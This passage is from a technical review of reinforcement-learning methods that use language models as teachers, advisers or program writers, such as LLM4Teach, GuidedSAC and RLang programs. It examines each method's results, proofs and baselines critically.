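An early lead can also be temporary. In another network-defence experiment, reported in *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025), students with a fading teacher reached the teacher's level by about episode 20, in about a fifth of the episodes plain PPO needed. Plain PPO had caught up with them by about episode 180.

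### How much the skills contribute

Zhou and colleagues compare LLM4Teach with three alternatives. In the first, the language model picks skills and nothing is trained. The second is hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which the learner has the same skills but no language model and has to discover from reward which skill to use. The third is plain PPO, which has neither the skills nor the language model. The table gives each method's success rate at the end of training, with the average number of steps per episode in brackets.

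| Task | Language model alone | LLM4Teach | Hierarchical RL | Unaided PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleDoorKey | 100% (22) | 96.4% (30) | 96.0% (50) | 10.1% (144) |
| LavaDoorKey | 54.6% (16) | 90.9% (37) | 85.1% (43) | 5.0% (150) |
| ColoredDoorKey | 46.8% (91) | 94.0% (36) | 95.8% (43) | 6.6% (146) |
| DivergedDoorKey | 37.2% (50) | 93.1% (31) | 98.0% (27) | 1.9% (60) |
| Nav & Pick (Habitat) | 62% (330) | 69% (233) | 12% (535) | 0% (603) |

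In MiniGrid, most of the final success comes from the skills. The hierarchical learner reached success rates of 85% to 98% without a language model, while plain PPO reached at most 10%. LLM4Teach did better than the hierarchical learner on LavaDoorKey, about the same on SimpleDoorKey, and slightly worse on the other two tasks. The language model made learning faster, since the hierarchical learner needed more than 10,000 rounds, or 100,000 episodes, on every task.

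The student outperformed its teacher on the three harder MiniGrid tasks because the reward let it correct the teacher's mistakes. In one example, the language model recommended the red key to an agent that could see a red key, a blue key and a blue door. At other times it told the agent to keep exploring after it had found everything it needed, or to pick up a second key when its hands were full. Some of the failures may come from the skills, which Zhou and colleagues designed for SimpleDoorKey, a task without lava. The language model's episodes on LavaDoorKey were short, probably because the agent died early.

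Each MiniGrid result is an average over 1,000 test runs. This measures a trained student's performance precisely but doesn't show how much performance would vary between students from separate training runs.

In Habitat, a more realistic simulator, a wheeled robot with an arm has to drive to a table and pick up an object. Zhou and colleagues trained a neural network beforehand for each of the two skills, navigating and picking. The language model, Vicuna-7b, matters more here, because the hierarchical learner with the same two skills reached only 12%. However, the student's seven-point lead over its teacher may be chance, since it is about one standard error with 100 test runs. The teacher's weight reaches zero only after 10 million rounds, when the plotted training ends, so it's unclear whether the student would keep its skill without the teacher.

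The robot has only two skills, so the language model mainly has to choose driving to the table before reaching for the object. A one-line rule could do the same, and for the MiniGrid tasks a short program could pick the key that matches the door. Zhou and colleagues didn't test such a program as the teacher, so their results don't show how much of the benefit comes from using a language model rather than from having the steps in the right order.

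### Advice without ready-made skills

LVLM2P, from *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Large Vision Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Luu and colleagues, 2025), removes the skills and the written description. It gives images of four other MiniGrid tasks to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model that reads pictures as well as text. The model first writes down where the agent and its target are, then gives a probability for each movement, for example 0.8 for turning left, 0.05 for turning right and 0.15 for going forward. The model writes these numbers itself, whereas LLM4Teach gets its probabilities by counting replies. The student trains on its usual loss plus the KL penalty.

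Gemini succeeded in about 96% of attempts by itself. Its advice reduced the number of steps needed to reach a given return by an average factor of 2.56 for PPO and 2.86 for A2C, an older algorithm of the same family. On LavaGap, where the agent crosses a strip of lava through a gap, PPO reached a return of 0.91 after 5,260 steps with advice and about 11,100 without. Each result averages three seeds. The effect of advice is much smaller than in LLM4Teach, partly because the unaided learners could make progress on these tasks. Gemini also had information the learners lacked, since it saw the whole grid.

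LVLM2P keeps the weight on the penalty constant. On LavaGap, the best weight was 0.01, and success declined at weights above 1. A weight this small can remain throughout training without holding the student back, but it probably wouldn't be enough on a task where the student never finds the reward. In ColoredDoorKey, a constant weight of 0.1 failed.

TeLL-Drive applies advice to driving. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *TeLL-Drive*, had GPT-4o-mini choose among five manoeuvres, such as slowing down or turning left. The prompt includes an estimate of the collision risk and similar situations from a memory of up to 20. After a risky episode, the model reviews what went wrong and updates the memory. Instead of adding a penalty for disagreement, the student maximises its value estimate subject to a limit:

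$$\max_{\pi_S}\; \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_S, \pi_T) \le \sigma.$$

Differences below $\sigma$ are not penalised. $\sigma$ starts small and grows during training, so the student can gradually differ more from the teacher. GPT-4o-mini outputs one manoeuvre without probabilities, so part of the student's network learns to predict the teacher's choices and provides the probabilities.

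The teacher takes part in only the first 10% of at least 100,000 training steps. At four seconds per decision, 10,000 steps take about 11 hours, which is practical. The student's success rates were 88% at an intersection without traffic lights, 91% at a motorway merge and 100% in four-lane cruising, compared with 74%, 83% and 88% for the best baseline. Comparing the student with the same network trained without the teacher gives better evidence of whether the advice helps. The teacher sped up learning and raised the final reward in the two harder scenarios but made little difference in cruising. The student also beat GPT-4o-mini in all three scenarios. Once trained, it decides in about 0.004 seconds, while Dilu, a driving agent that consults a language model for every decision, takes four to six seconds.

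### A short list instead of a penalty

A language model can also narrow the student's choices. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses the model as a prior, a starting guess about which actions are sensible. In each state, the method draws five proposals from the model, and the Q-learner chooses only among those. Its update target also takes the maximum over the five proposals instead of over all actions. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, the five proposals can replace a list of up to 50 actions.

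If the number of proposals grows without limit, the probability of choosing action $a$ becomes proportional to

$$p_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big).$$

Suppose the language model gives one action a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, while the learner values them at 0.2 and 0.8. With $\alpha = 1$, the agent takes the first action 83% of the time, but with $\alpha = 0.2$, only 31%. The learner's experience therefore overrides the language model's advice only when the gap between the learner's values is large relative to $\alpha$.

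On a cooking task, a learner trained on about 1,000 stored steps with the proposals earned a reward of 1.01. The same kind of learner without them stayed at 0.32 with up to 12,000 steps. Yan and colleagues base their claim of at least 90% fewer samples on this comparison. However, the learner without proposals reached 1.33 with 24,000 steps, more than the 1.19 reached by the learner with proposals at 4,000 steps.

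The short list can also leave out the right action. If the model proposes that action one time in ten, it is missing from five proposals 59% of the time. Lengthening the list from five proposals to ten at test time raised the success rate on familiar ALFWorld tasks from 62% to 77%. Unlike LLM4Teach, this method still needs the language model after training, because the learner chooses from its proposals.

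### Weighting the teacher by its own doubt

A fixed schedule reduces the teacher's influence at the same rate in every state, whether or not its advice there is reliable. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2024), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, set the weight separately for each state. Their teacher is BERT, a small language model that predates chatbots. They run it several times on the same description, each time switching off a random tenth of the units in its network, and average the results. The more evenly the average spreads over the possible actions, the greater the uncertainty $H$, which runs from 0 to 1. The agent then acts according to

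$$P(a) = (1-H)\,P_{\text{LLM}}(a) + H\,P_{\text{agent}}(a).$$

If $H$ is 0.2 and the teacher and the agent give "forward" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the agent goes forward with probability 0.78. The teacher shares control, as GPT-4's program does in RLingua, so the agent doesn't reach every state by its own choices.

On a MiniGrid task with a key and a door, the area under the reward curve was 4,319 with this weighting, 2,978 with a straight-line fade and 938 with no teacher. A version with a single run of BERT scored 4,240, so the repeated runs contributed little and the gain came from adjusting the weight to each state. All of these experiments used the same seed.

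In *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues (2026) used the same formula in their method, ULPS, and trained BERT on 21,500 examples from an A\* planner. BERT then chose the planner's action 99.17% of the time. On the same kind of task, ULPS succeeded in 99.9% of 1,000 training episodes on a four-by-four grid and 99.7% on an eight-by-eight grid. Plain PPO succeeded in 5.9% and 0%, respectively.

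These success rates mostly measure BERT's performance. The PPO agent gets its first update after 50 episodes, and on the smaller grid ULPS failed only once in 1,000 episodes. The combined policy must therefore have succeeded in at least 49 of the first 50 episodes, before the agent had learned anything. Bhatta and colleagues don't report how well the agent does without BERT. They also used a single seed and always put the key, the door and the goal on the same squares.

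One baseline's result is hard to explain. BERT starts in full control and gradually gives up control, yet the baseline succeeded only once in 1,000 episodes on the larger grid. If BERT can solve that grid almost every time under ULPS, the baseline should also have solved it in the early episodes.

The language model probably adds nothing in ULPS. The A\* planner that produced its training examples could advise the learner directly, without errors and without eight runs of BERT per step. BERT would be useful if it could advise where the planner can't, for example where no map is available, but the planner has the full map in this task. Two missing comparisons would settle the question: one with the planner itself as the teacher, and one with a small network trained only on the same 21,500 examples. The earlier method has the same problem, because Shoaeinaeini and Harrison also trained BERT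 on the answers of a program that had access to the best action. ChatGLM-turbo had no such training, so any knowledge of keys and doors in its advice came from the language model itself.

Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, tested unmodified Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on two tasks in BabyAI, another grid world, using 20 seeds. Asking for advice at every step was worse than never asking, because the models' poor suggestions kept overriding the learner's improving policy. Asking only when the learner was uncertain was also worse than never asking, because the learner was uncertain almost everywhere.

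Their own rule makes a query only when the predicted benefit of the answer justifies it. On one task, it raised the return by about 0.03 over never asking, with 75 to 82 queries instead of about 3,400. On the other, it made no measurable difference. Making the same number of queries at the start of each episode worked just as well, so the gain came from asking rarely on a task where advice helps. The experiment gives no evidence that choosing when to ask adds to that gain.

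## GuidedSAC: a language model steps in during training

In LLM4Teach and similar methods, the teacher gives advice on individual states. A language model can also review a recording of the learner's latest attempt and then change how the learner acts for the next thousand steps, which takes far fewer replies from the model. GuidedSAC, introduced by Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) in *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control*, does this with two models, an adviser that studies the recording and a coder that writes a controller program. The paper proves that a learner can benefit from a very imperfect helper, but the proof depends on conditions that the implementation only partly meets.

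### An adviser, a coder and a correction

Training is divided into windows, which last 1,000 steps in the two continuous control tasks. Each window has four stages:

1. The adviser, qwen3-vl-plus, reads the latest trajectory as numbers and as a series of images. It decides whether to intervene and, if so, what needs to change.
2. The coder, qwen3-max-preview, turns the advice into a program that outputs a correction $\Delta a$ for any state.
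3. At each step the learner picks an action $a$, and the environment carries out $a + \Delta a$.
4. The replay buffer stores the sum, along with the reward and the next state.

For example, if the learner pushes a car with a force of 0.1 and the program adds 0.6, the car receives 0.7 and the buffer records 0.7. Because GuidedSAC's learner trains on the whole action, it can eventually produce that action itself and no longer need the program. In LLM-TALE, the learner instead corrected a controller that stayed in place.

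The program calculates its correction from the state alone, without taking the learner's action into account. Once the learner has learned to push with 0.6 by itself, the same program raises the total to 1.2, which is beyond the car's limit of 1. A correction that helps a weak learner can therefore disrupt a better one, unless the coder rewrites the program or the adviser withdraws it.

The prompts have five parts: a definition of the task, background information, instructions to reason step by step, hints about the task, and a code template. The adviser gets the first four, and the coder gets the template as well. For Humanoid, a simulated robot with 17 joints that has to learn to walk, the background explains that the images show the robot from the side, moving right. The adviser has to work out how to recognise a bad posture, whether the arms and legs are coordinated, and what to change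 and what to leave alone. It then proposes the single most needed improvement. The hint tells it to first make sure that both legs move in a sinusoidal (smoothly swinging) pattern.

Consulting the adviser once per window is cheap, since a hundred windows cover 100,000 steps.

### What soft actor-critic does with the corrected steps

The learner is SAC, the algorithm that LORO used for its pendulum task. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, designed it to collect reward while acting as randomly as possible. It maximises

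$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_t + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices, and $\alpha$ sets how much randomness is worth. The policy moves towards probabilities proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$. If two actions are worth 1.0 and 0.8, a learner with $\alpha = 0.2$ takes the better one 73% of the time, and a learner with $\alpha = 0.01$ takes it practically always.

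Because SAC is off-policy, GuidedSAC needs no imitation loss. GuidedSAC's critic, unlike RLingua's, also trains on the program's steps, so one success during a window immediately gives the critic a reward to learn from.

Ma and colleagues argue that PPO and other policy-gradient methods are less suitable because, when a program replaces the learner's action, the learner's network had no part in the choice and the update for that step is zero. LEED avoided this problem by treating GPT-3.5's choices as the vehicle's own. Ma and colleagues' derivation covers only replacement. When the program adds a correction to the learner's action, that action is still part of the sum, so the network can still learn from that step.

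### The convergence argument

Let $g(s)$ be 1 in states where the adviser lets the program help and 0 elsewhere. Let $\pi$ be the learner's policy, and $\pi_{\text{int}}$ the policy that results when the program intervenes. The data then come from a mixed policy,

$$\tilde\pi(a \mid s) = g(s)\,\pi_{\text{int}}(a \mid s) + (1 - g(s))\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

The analysis alternates between two steps. The evaluation step calculates how good the mixed policy is. It starts from any set of values and repeatedly applies

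$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s',\, a' \sim \tilde\pi}\left[Q(s',a')\right].$$

Each application multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the error falls below 1% of its original size after 459 applications. The improvement step then moves the learner's policy as close as possible to $\exp(Q^{\tilde\pi}/\alpha)$, rescaled to sum to 1. The new policy is at least as good as the mixed one in every state, provided that the learner's network can represent the mixed policy.

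If the mixed policy is also at least as good as the learner's old policy in every state, the two results combine:

$$V^{\pi_{\text{new}}}(s) \;\ge\; V^{\tilde\pi}(s) \;\ge\; V^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s) \quad \text{for all } s.$$

The learner's values can then only rise, and they must level off because the rewards are bounded. Ma and colleagues conclude that the learner converges to the optimal policy. Leveling off alone doesn't prove this, but the standard argument for SAC completes the proof. It shows that the values stop rising only when the policy is already the best response to its own values, which makes it the best policy the network can represent.

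The inequality also shows why the program need not be optimal. Suppose that from some state the learner can expect a return of 2, the program 5 and the best possible policy 10. The improvement step guarantees the learner a return of at least 2 without the program and at least 5 with it. Once the learner reaches 6, the program would lower the mixed policy's return to 5, so the adviser has to switch it off.

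Ma and colleagues prove faster improvement in the sense that the guaranteed minimum after one round is higher when the program beats the current learner wherever it acts. The result doesn't establish how far above the minimum either learner would land, so it can't by itself show that guided training takes fewer steps.

### How would the adviser know?

Both results assume that the program steps in only where it helps. Ma and colleagues call this reasonable, since the adviser can always choose not to intervene. But the adviser would have to recognise when the program is worse than the unaided learner, and it never sees the two side by side. It also makes its first decision before the program exists. The Humanoid prompt states that the robot's controller has flaws and asks for the most needed improvement, which gives the adviser little reason to answer that no help is needed.

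A program that would do better than the learner from a given state can still do harm if it acts only in that state. For example, if a robot is at the foot of a ladder, the program might climb it and earn 10, while the learner would stay on the ground and earn 2. If the program acts only at the foot, the learner takes over halfway up, falls and earns −5. GuidedSAC avoids this by letting the program act for the rest of the episode once the adviser decides to intervene.

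Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, replace the judgement with an estimate. Their method, TS2C, first lets the teacher play by itself to collect data, and several networks learn from these data how much return the teacher can expect. During training the teacher takes over when

$$V^{\pi_T}(s) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_S}\left[Q^{\pi_T}(s,a)\right] > \varepsilon,$$

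that is, when letting the student choose the next action would cost the teacher more than $\varepsilon$ in expected return. It also takes over when the networks disagree strongly, because the state is then probably unfamiliar. Xue and colleagues show that the return of the mixed policy is at most

$$\frac{(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

below the teacher's, where $\beta$ is the share of control the teacher takes, weighted by how much the two policies differ. With $\beta = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the loss is at most 5. This limit protects against a bad student, but it measures the mixed policy against the teacher, whereas GuidedSAC's theorem needs a mixed policy that beats the learner.

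In driving-simulator tests averaged over four seeds, TS2C's students converged within 200,000 steps whether their teacher was good, mediocre or poor, while two older methods did much worse with the weaker teachers. One of these methods steps in whenever the student acts differently from the teacher, so a cautious teacher that always follows a slow car never lets the student overtake. GuidedSAC could use a value estimate similar to TS2C's, since a controller program can play as many trial episodes as are needed to train the value networks.

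### Two versions of the value update

The implementation of GuidedSAC differs from its theory in one important respect. The lemmas average the value of the next state over the mixed policy's actions. The implemented update, like the one in the original SAC, averages over the learner's actions:

$$V(s) \approx \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[Q(s,a) - \alpha \ln \pi(a \mid s)\right].$$

Suppose the car is one push away from the flag. Pushing right is worth 100 and pushing left is worth nothing. The program always pushes right, and the learner does so half the time. Ignoring entropy, this state's value is 100 in the theory but 50 in the implementation. The implementation's value rises to 100 only as the learner comes to prefer pushing right, which also delays the rise in the values of earlier states.

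GuidedSAC as implemented is therefore ordinary SAC with an unusual way of collecting data, which makes convergence easier to guarantee. Haarnoja and colleagues prove that SAC's two alternating steps reach the best policy from any starting policy, if the number of actions is finite and the calculations are exact. Their proof requires nothing of an adviser. In every experiment, the adviser also stops intervening at a preset step, after which the learner is plain SAC. The implementation loses the guarantee of faster improvement, because the critic no longer measures the mixed policy.

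The implemented version may still be the better choice, because a critic that averages over the mixed policy learns the value of each state assuming the program will keep helping. A robot might learn that leaning far forward is safe because the program always catches it, then fall once the program is removed. TS2C averages over the mixed policy but also subtracts a penalty just before each takeover, which teaches the student to avoid states where it needs help.

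*Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022) offers a theory that better explains why the data alone could speed up learning. It studies a learner that explores with occasional random actions. Without help, the number of samples this learner needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task. With four actions to choose from, for example, doubling a ten-step task raises the number of random attempts needed from about a million to about a trillion. The growth is only polynomial if a guide policy visits the states a good policy would visit. This coverage requirement is like the one behind LORO's guarantee, and a program that performs poorly can meet it.

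### Four small tasks and three novelty bonuses

The usual remedy for poor exploration, when no demonstrations are available, is a novelty bonus: an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. Ma and colleagues compare GuidedSAC with three such methods, which *RLeXplore* (2024), a software library for this kind of research, describes as follows:

- RND trains one network to predict the output of another, fixed network with random weights. The prediction error is large in states the learner has rarely seen, and that error is the bonus.
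- ICM learns how the environment responds to actions and pays a bonus for outcomes that it predicts badly.
- E3B extends visit counting to continuous states. In a small grid, its bonus shrinks in proportion to the number of visits.

Ma and colleagues object that valuable states are harder to find than new ones. In FrozenLake, a learner that seeks new states may just fall into different holes. Their comparison covers FrozenLake, CliffWalking, the card game Blackjack, and Taxi, a grid world where the agent picks up and delivers passengers. Actions in these tasks come from a short list and can't be added together, so the program's action replaces the learner's.

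GuidedSAC earned the highest reward on all four tasks. But on CliffWalking and Taxi, the coder's first program was already optimal, so the learner only had to copy it, and running the program would have solved the task without any training. Only Blackjack and FrozenLake test whether an imperfect helper speeds up learning.

The competing methods may also have been at a disadvantage because of the coefficient that sets the size of their bonus relative to the ordinary reward. Ma and colleagues set it to 0.0001 for most experiments and to 1 for CliffWalking and Taxi, and they mention no search for better values. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022), which introduced E3B, found that every method needed its coefficient tuned for best performance, and chose 1 for E3B and 0.1 for ICM. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Intrinsic Reward Model* (2025) calls the starting coefficient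 "critical for all the experiments" and chose values between 0.1 and 0.25. Those papers used different games and reward scales, so their values don't carry over exactly, but 0.0001 is a thousand times smaller than the lowest of them.

On FrozenLake, a learner with this novelty bonus would behave almost exactly like plain SAC. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and four actions, SAC's own entropy term adds at most $0.01 \times \ln 4 \approx 0.014$ per step. A novelty score of 1 would add 0.0001, about 140 times less.

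Ma and colleagues report that E3B slowed learning on CliffWalking. They suggest that random play is enough to find the path in such a small grid, which makes any bonus a distraction. The coefficient may also have been too large, which would explain the result too. Each step gives a reward of −1, and E3B's bonus for a square that is new in the current episode could be about 1. The learner could then wander over the whole grid without a net penalty, and the 13-step shortest path would have no advantage.

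### MountainCar without a language model

The clearest demonstration of GuidedSAC is on the continuous version of MountainCar. The agent receives a reward of 100 for reaching the flag at the top of the hill and a small penalty for every push. Pushing at full force for 100 steps incurs a total penalty of 10, so a successful run can return 90. But until it first reaches the flag, the agent receives only penalties, and the best policy it has found is to stand still for a return of zero.

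Plain SAC did that. SAC with RND found the flag after about 80,000 steps. GuidedSAC's program intervened between steps 50,000 and 53,000 with a simple rocking motion, and the reward rose immediately. The learner kept rocking after the intervention ended. Its policy looked completely different before and after the intervention, which is good evidence that it had learned the strategy from a few thousand steps of data.

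A language model isn't necessary to solve this task, though. In *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues (2022) trained SAC and two related algorithms on it with two kinds of random noise added to the actions, ten runs each. Learning failed with Gaussian noise, which is independent at every step, so its pushes mostly cancel out. Learning succeeded with Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, which changes gradually and so pushes the car the same way for a while. An agent that acted on the noise alone earned about −30 with either kind, so the early scores didn't show the difference. A trained SAC agent from the same software library that Ma and colleagues used has an average score of 94.5, according to its Hugging Face page, *SAC Agent playing MountainCarContinuous-v0*.

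Plain SAC therefore failed in this experiment because of its default exploration. Changing the noise takes much less computation than running two language models, but it is not a general fix. López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to... Red?*, tested 48 kinds and schedules of gradually changing noise with SAC on four robot tasks, using 30 seeds. Such noise moved an untrained arm up to 61 cm from its starting point, compared with 25 cm for independent noise. Most of the 48 sped up learning on average, but none significantly raised the final success rate, and none made a significant difference for a robot hand that had to rotate a block. Hollenstein and colleagues found that wider exploration was associated with worse results in most of their environments, which supports the view that novelty and value are different.

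Ma and colleagues also varied when the help on MountainCar began and how long it lasted, with the adviser's judgement switched off. Earlier starts worked better (they tested 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 steps), and a moderate duration worked best (they tested 1,000, 3,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps). They explain that the learner's own steps in the buffer outnumber those from a short intervention, while a long intervention keeps the learner from finding something better. The program also adds the same push when the learner is already competent, which could be part of the reason.

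Starting the program earlier also gives it a larger share of the training data. If the buffer keeps everything, a 3,000-step intervention that begins at step 5,000 makes up 37.5% of the buffer when it ends, or about 96 of the 256 steps in each training batch. One that begins at step 40,000 makes up 7%, or about 18 steps per batch. The benefit of early help may come from this larger share as well as from the timing, and the experiment can't separate the two. No experiment compares the adviser's decisions with a fixed timetable either, so we don't know how much it helps to have a language model choose the moment.

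### Humanoid, and a disagreement about dates

Humanoid is the hardest test, with 17 joints to control at once, although Haarnoja and colleagues showed that SAC could learn a version of it unaided. Ma and colleagues report that GuidedSAC at first learned more slowly than plain SAC, because the robot couldn't keep its balance even with guidance. After about 700,000 steps its reward rose sharply, and it finished ahead of both SAC and SAC with RND. They conclude that guidance works best once the learner has basic competence, since the program can then refine the robot's gait instead of trying to keep it from falling.

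The description of the learning curves instead places the intervention between steps 700,000 and 800,000, while the list of settings has guidance ending at step 900,000. If the program did nothing before step 700,000, GuidedSAC was the same as SAC until then. Its slower start would then be due to chance and wouldn't be evidence that early help fails. Ma and colleagues don't report how many seeds they used, and the shading on their curves marks the intervention periods, not the spread between runs. Without knowing how much results vary by chance, it is hard to judge the lead at the end.

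The learners' gaits also differed, with plain SAC taking rapid small hops on one leg and GuidedSAC running on two legs in a coordinated way. Reward alone doesn't separate these gaits clearly, because the task rewards moving forward and staying upright, not looking natural. Guidance can thus determine which of several rewarding behaviours a learner settles on. However, the idea of swinging both legs came from the hint that Ma and colleagues wrote into the prompt, so this result can't be credited to the adviser's analysis of the replays.

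Ma and colleagues expect the method to help less on larger robots. On the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, a language model might give sensible advice about some joints, but correcting only those may barely change the robot's performance. Their programs also can't extract much from raw images, which a game like Minecraft would require. They propose letting a language model choose the corrections directly once its replies become fast and cheap enough.

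## Advice damaged on purpose: how wrong can the demonstrations be?

GuidedSAC's proof allows for a flawed helper, and TS2C's students coped with poor teachers, but neither shows which mistakes do the most harm. A program written by a language model often has several interacting flaws, so it's hard to trace a bad result to any one of them. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, published in November 2026, Anurag Kadkol and Lawson Wong start from a working program and break one or two parts of it at a time. They also propose a way to learn from a flawed program without copying its actions.

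### Programs in a small language

Claude Sonnet 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, writes the programs in RLang. Rodriguez-Sanchez, Spiegel and colleagues designed this language to give a learner background knowledge about its task (*RLang*, 2022). Kadkol and Wong use two of its building blocks. A Feature computes a fact, such as whether a key is in view, and a Policy picks an action by applying if-then rules to such facts. RLang programs may be incomplete. Where no rule applies, the software returns "unknown", and the learner must work out what to do itself.

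Claude's prompt contains RLang's grammar, annotated example programs, and a description of the task, sometimes with a strategy written in words. The researchers run the program Claude writes, and if the agent fails, they describe the failure to Claude in plain language and ask for a new version. The tasks come from MiniGrid, the grid worlds used to test LLM4Teach. Claude needed no corrections for Empty, where the agent only has to walk to a goal square. It needed about six for BlockedUnlockPickup, where the agent has to clear an obstacle from a locked door, unlock it and fetch a box from the next room.

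According to the paper, producing a program takes no interaction with the environment, but this procedure runs every draft there. The test runs probably take few steps. The larger burden is that a person has to watch them and work out what went wrong.

### The rules for unlocking a door

In Unlock, the agent has to pick up a key and open a locked door. It sees a square of seven by seven tiles in front of it. According to the Farama Foundation, which maintains MiniGrid, three numbers describe each tile: the type of object, its colour and, for a door, whether it is open (0), closed (1) or locked (2). Claude's program looks up the tile directly ahead of the agent, scans the other tiles for a key or a door, and then applies the first of these rules that fits:

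1. If an open door is directly ahead, step forward.
2. If a closed or locked door is directly ahead, use "toggle", the action that opens doors.
3. If a key is directly ahead, pick it up.
4. If a key is elsewhere in view, go towards it.
5. If a door is elsewhere in view, go towards it.
6. Otherwise explore, turning right at walls and walking across empty floor.

To go towards something, the agent turns if the target is directly to its left or right. Otherwise it steps forward, or turns right if something is in the way.

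The program as printed has a serious gap because it never checks whether the agent holds the key. According to a comment, the agent already has the key when rule 5 applies, but the rule also applies when the key is behind the agent, out of view. The agent would then walk to the door without the key, and rule 2 would make it toggle the locked door. This does nothing, so the agent's view wouldn't change and it would keep toggling until time ran out. The check would be easy to add because MiniGrid shows a carried object on the agent's own tile, which Claude's search for a key deliberately skips. The paper prints a condensed version of the program, so the full one may contain the check.

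Kadkol and Wong observed two similar failures in the longer UnlockPickup task, in which the agent also has to put down the key and fetch a box from the next room. In one, the agent alternated between the same few actions, and in the other, it walked in a closed loop. Both are easy to explain, because a program with no memory or randomness always responds to the same view with the same action. Once the agent returns to an earlier situation, it repeats everything that followed.

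### Method 1: pretraining on the program's successes

The learner is DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network (LORO's DDQN is a variant of it). In the first of the two methods, the program plays and the replay buffer keeps only the episodes that earned a reward. The network then trains on these episodes before its own practice begins, as in LORO. The loss has two equally weighted parts, one with the usual one-step target and one with a ten-step target. It lacks the imitation term that Hester and colleagues considered critical for pretraining to have any effect.

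Unlike in LORO, the demonstrator stays involved during practice. With probability $\varepsilon$, the agent ignores its own network and is equally likely to act at random or take the action that the program recommends. The value of $\varepsilon$ falls linearly from 0.5 to 0.05 over the first fifth of training and then stays there. In a run of two million steps, the program chooses a quarter of the actions at the start and one in forty from step 400,000 onwards, which adds up to about 95,000 actions over the whole run. Looping programs do less harm here than when they play whole episodes, because the agent's other actions keep breaking the loop.

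The pretrained learner outperformed plain DQN early in training on all four tasks. The gap was largest on the three tasks with keys and doors, where plain DQN stayed near zero for most of training.

To see how much quality matters, Kadkol and Wong also hand-wrote three programs for each of three tasks, imitating the range they had seen from Claude. The worst one reacts only to the tile directly ahead and never checks what the agent is carrying. The middle one gets the order of the steps right but steers poorly, and the best one also steers well. On Empty and Unlock, all three led to similar returns within a million steps. On UnlockPickup, the learner with the worst program had a return near zero for half a million steps and then levelled off at about 0.1. With the other two programs, the learner started at 0.3 to 0.4 and kept improving.

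### Method 2: keeping the values and dropping the actions

Pretraining on recorded actions makes the network prefer those actions, including the wrong ones. When reward is sparse, flawed demonstrations can also make rewarded steps rarer in the training data. If successful episodes take 32 steps, a training batch of 32 random steps contains a rewarded one about 64% of the time. If a flawed program takes 200 steps, this falls to 15%, and the reward must also propagate back through more steps.

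The second method, value warm start, therefore learns which situations are promising, not which actions to take:

1. The program plays 200 episodes, and the researchers keep all of them, including the failures.
2. A network, the clone, learns to copy the program's actions from the agent's own view.
3. The clone plays 200 new episodes by itself.
4. A second network, $V$, learns to predict the return that followed each view $o$ in the clone's episodes.
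5. The learner's network starts with $Q(o,a) = V(o)$ for every action $a$.

Step 4 minimises the average of $(V(o_t) - G_t)^2$, where $G_t$ is the discounted return from step $t$ to the end of the episode.

Every step gets a target directly, without waiting for the reward to propagate back through later steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a view 20 steps before a final reward of 0.9 gets a target of about 0.74. If the clone succeeds in only half of the episodes that pass through this view, the average target is 0.37.

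The clone is needed because the program in this experiment reads the full state of the grid, so it can walk straight to a key that the agent can't see. If $V$ came from the program's own episodes, a view of empty floor could get a high value that is achievable only by knowing where the key is. The clone has the same view as the agent, so its returns are a fairer estimate of that view's value.

A small example shows why method 1 carries over mistakes and method 2 doesn't. Suppose the agent is on square A, and the goal is two steps ahead, past square B. The program detours left from A to square D, then goes to B and on to the goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. In the program's episodes, B is worth 1, D is worth 0.9 and A is worth 0.81.

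| Action at A | Leads to | Method 1 starts at | Method 2 starts at | Target when first tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | B | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 |
| Left | D | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| Right, into a wall | A | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73 |

The targets in the last column are the same for both methods, and they rank the actions correctly. The methods differ in how soon the learner tries going forward. Under method 1, the learner's network always rates left highest and the program also recommends left, so the learner goes forward only by a random choice. This happens on one visit in twelve when $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, and one in 120 once $\varepsilon$ has fallen to 0.05. Under method 2, all three actions start equal. If the learner breaks ties at random, it goes forward on a quarter of its first visits. Trying to go right lowers the value of that action, so the learner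 stops preferring it.

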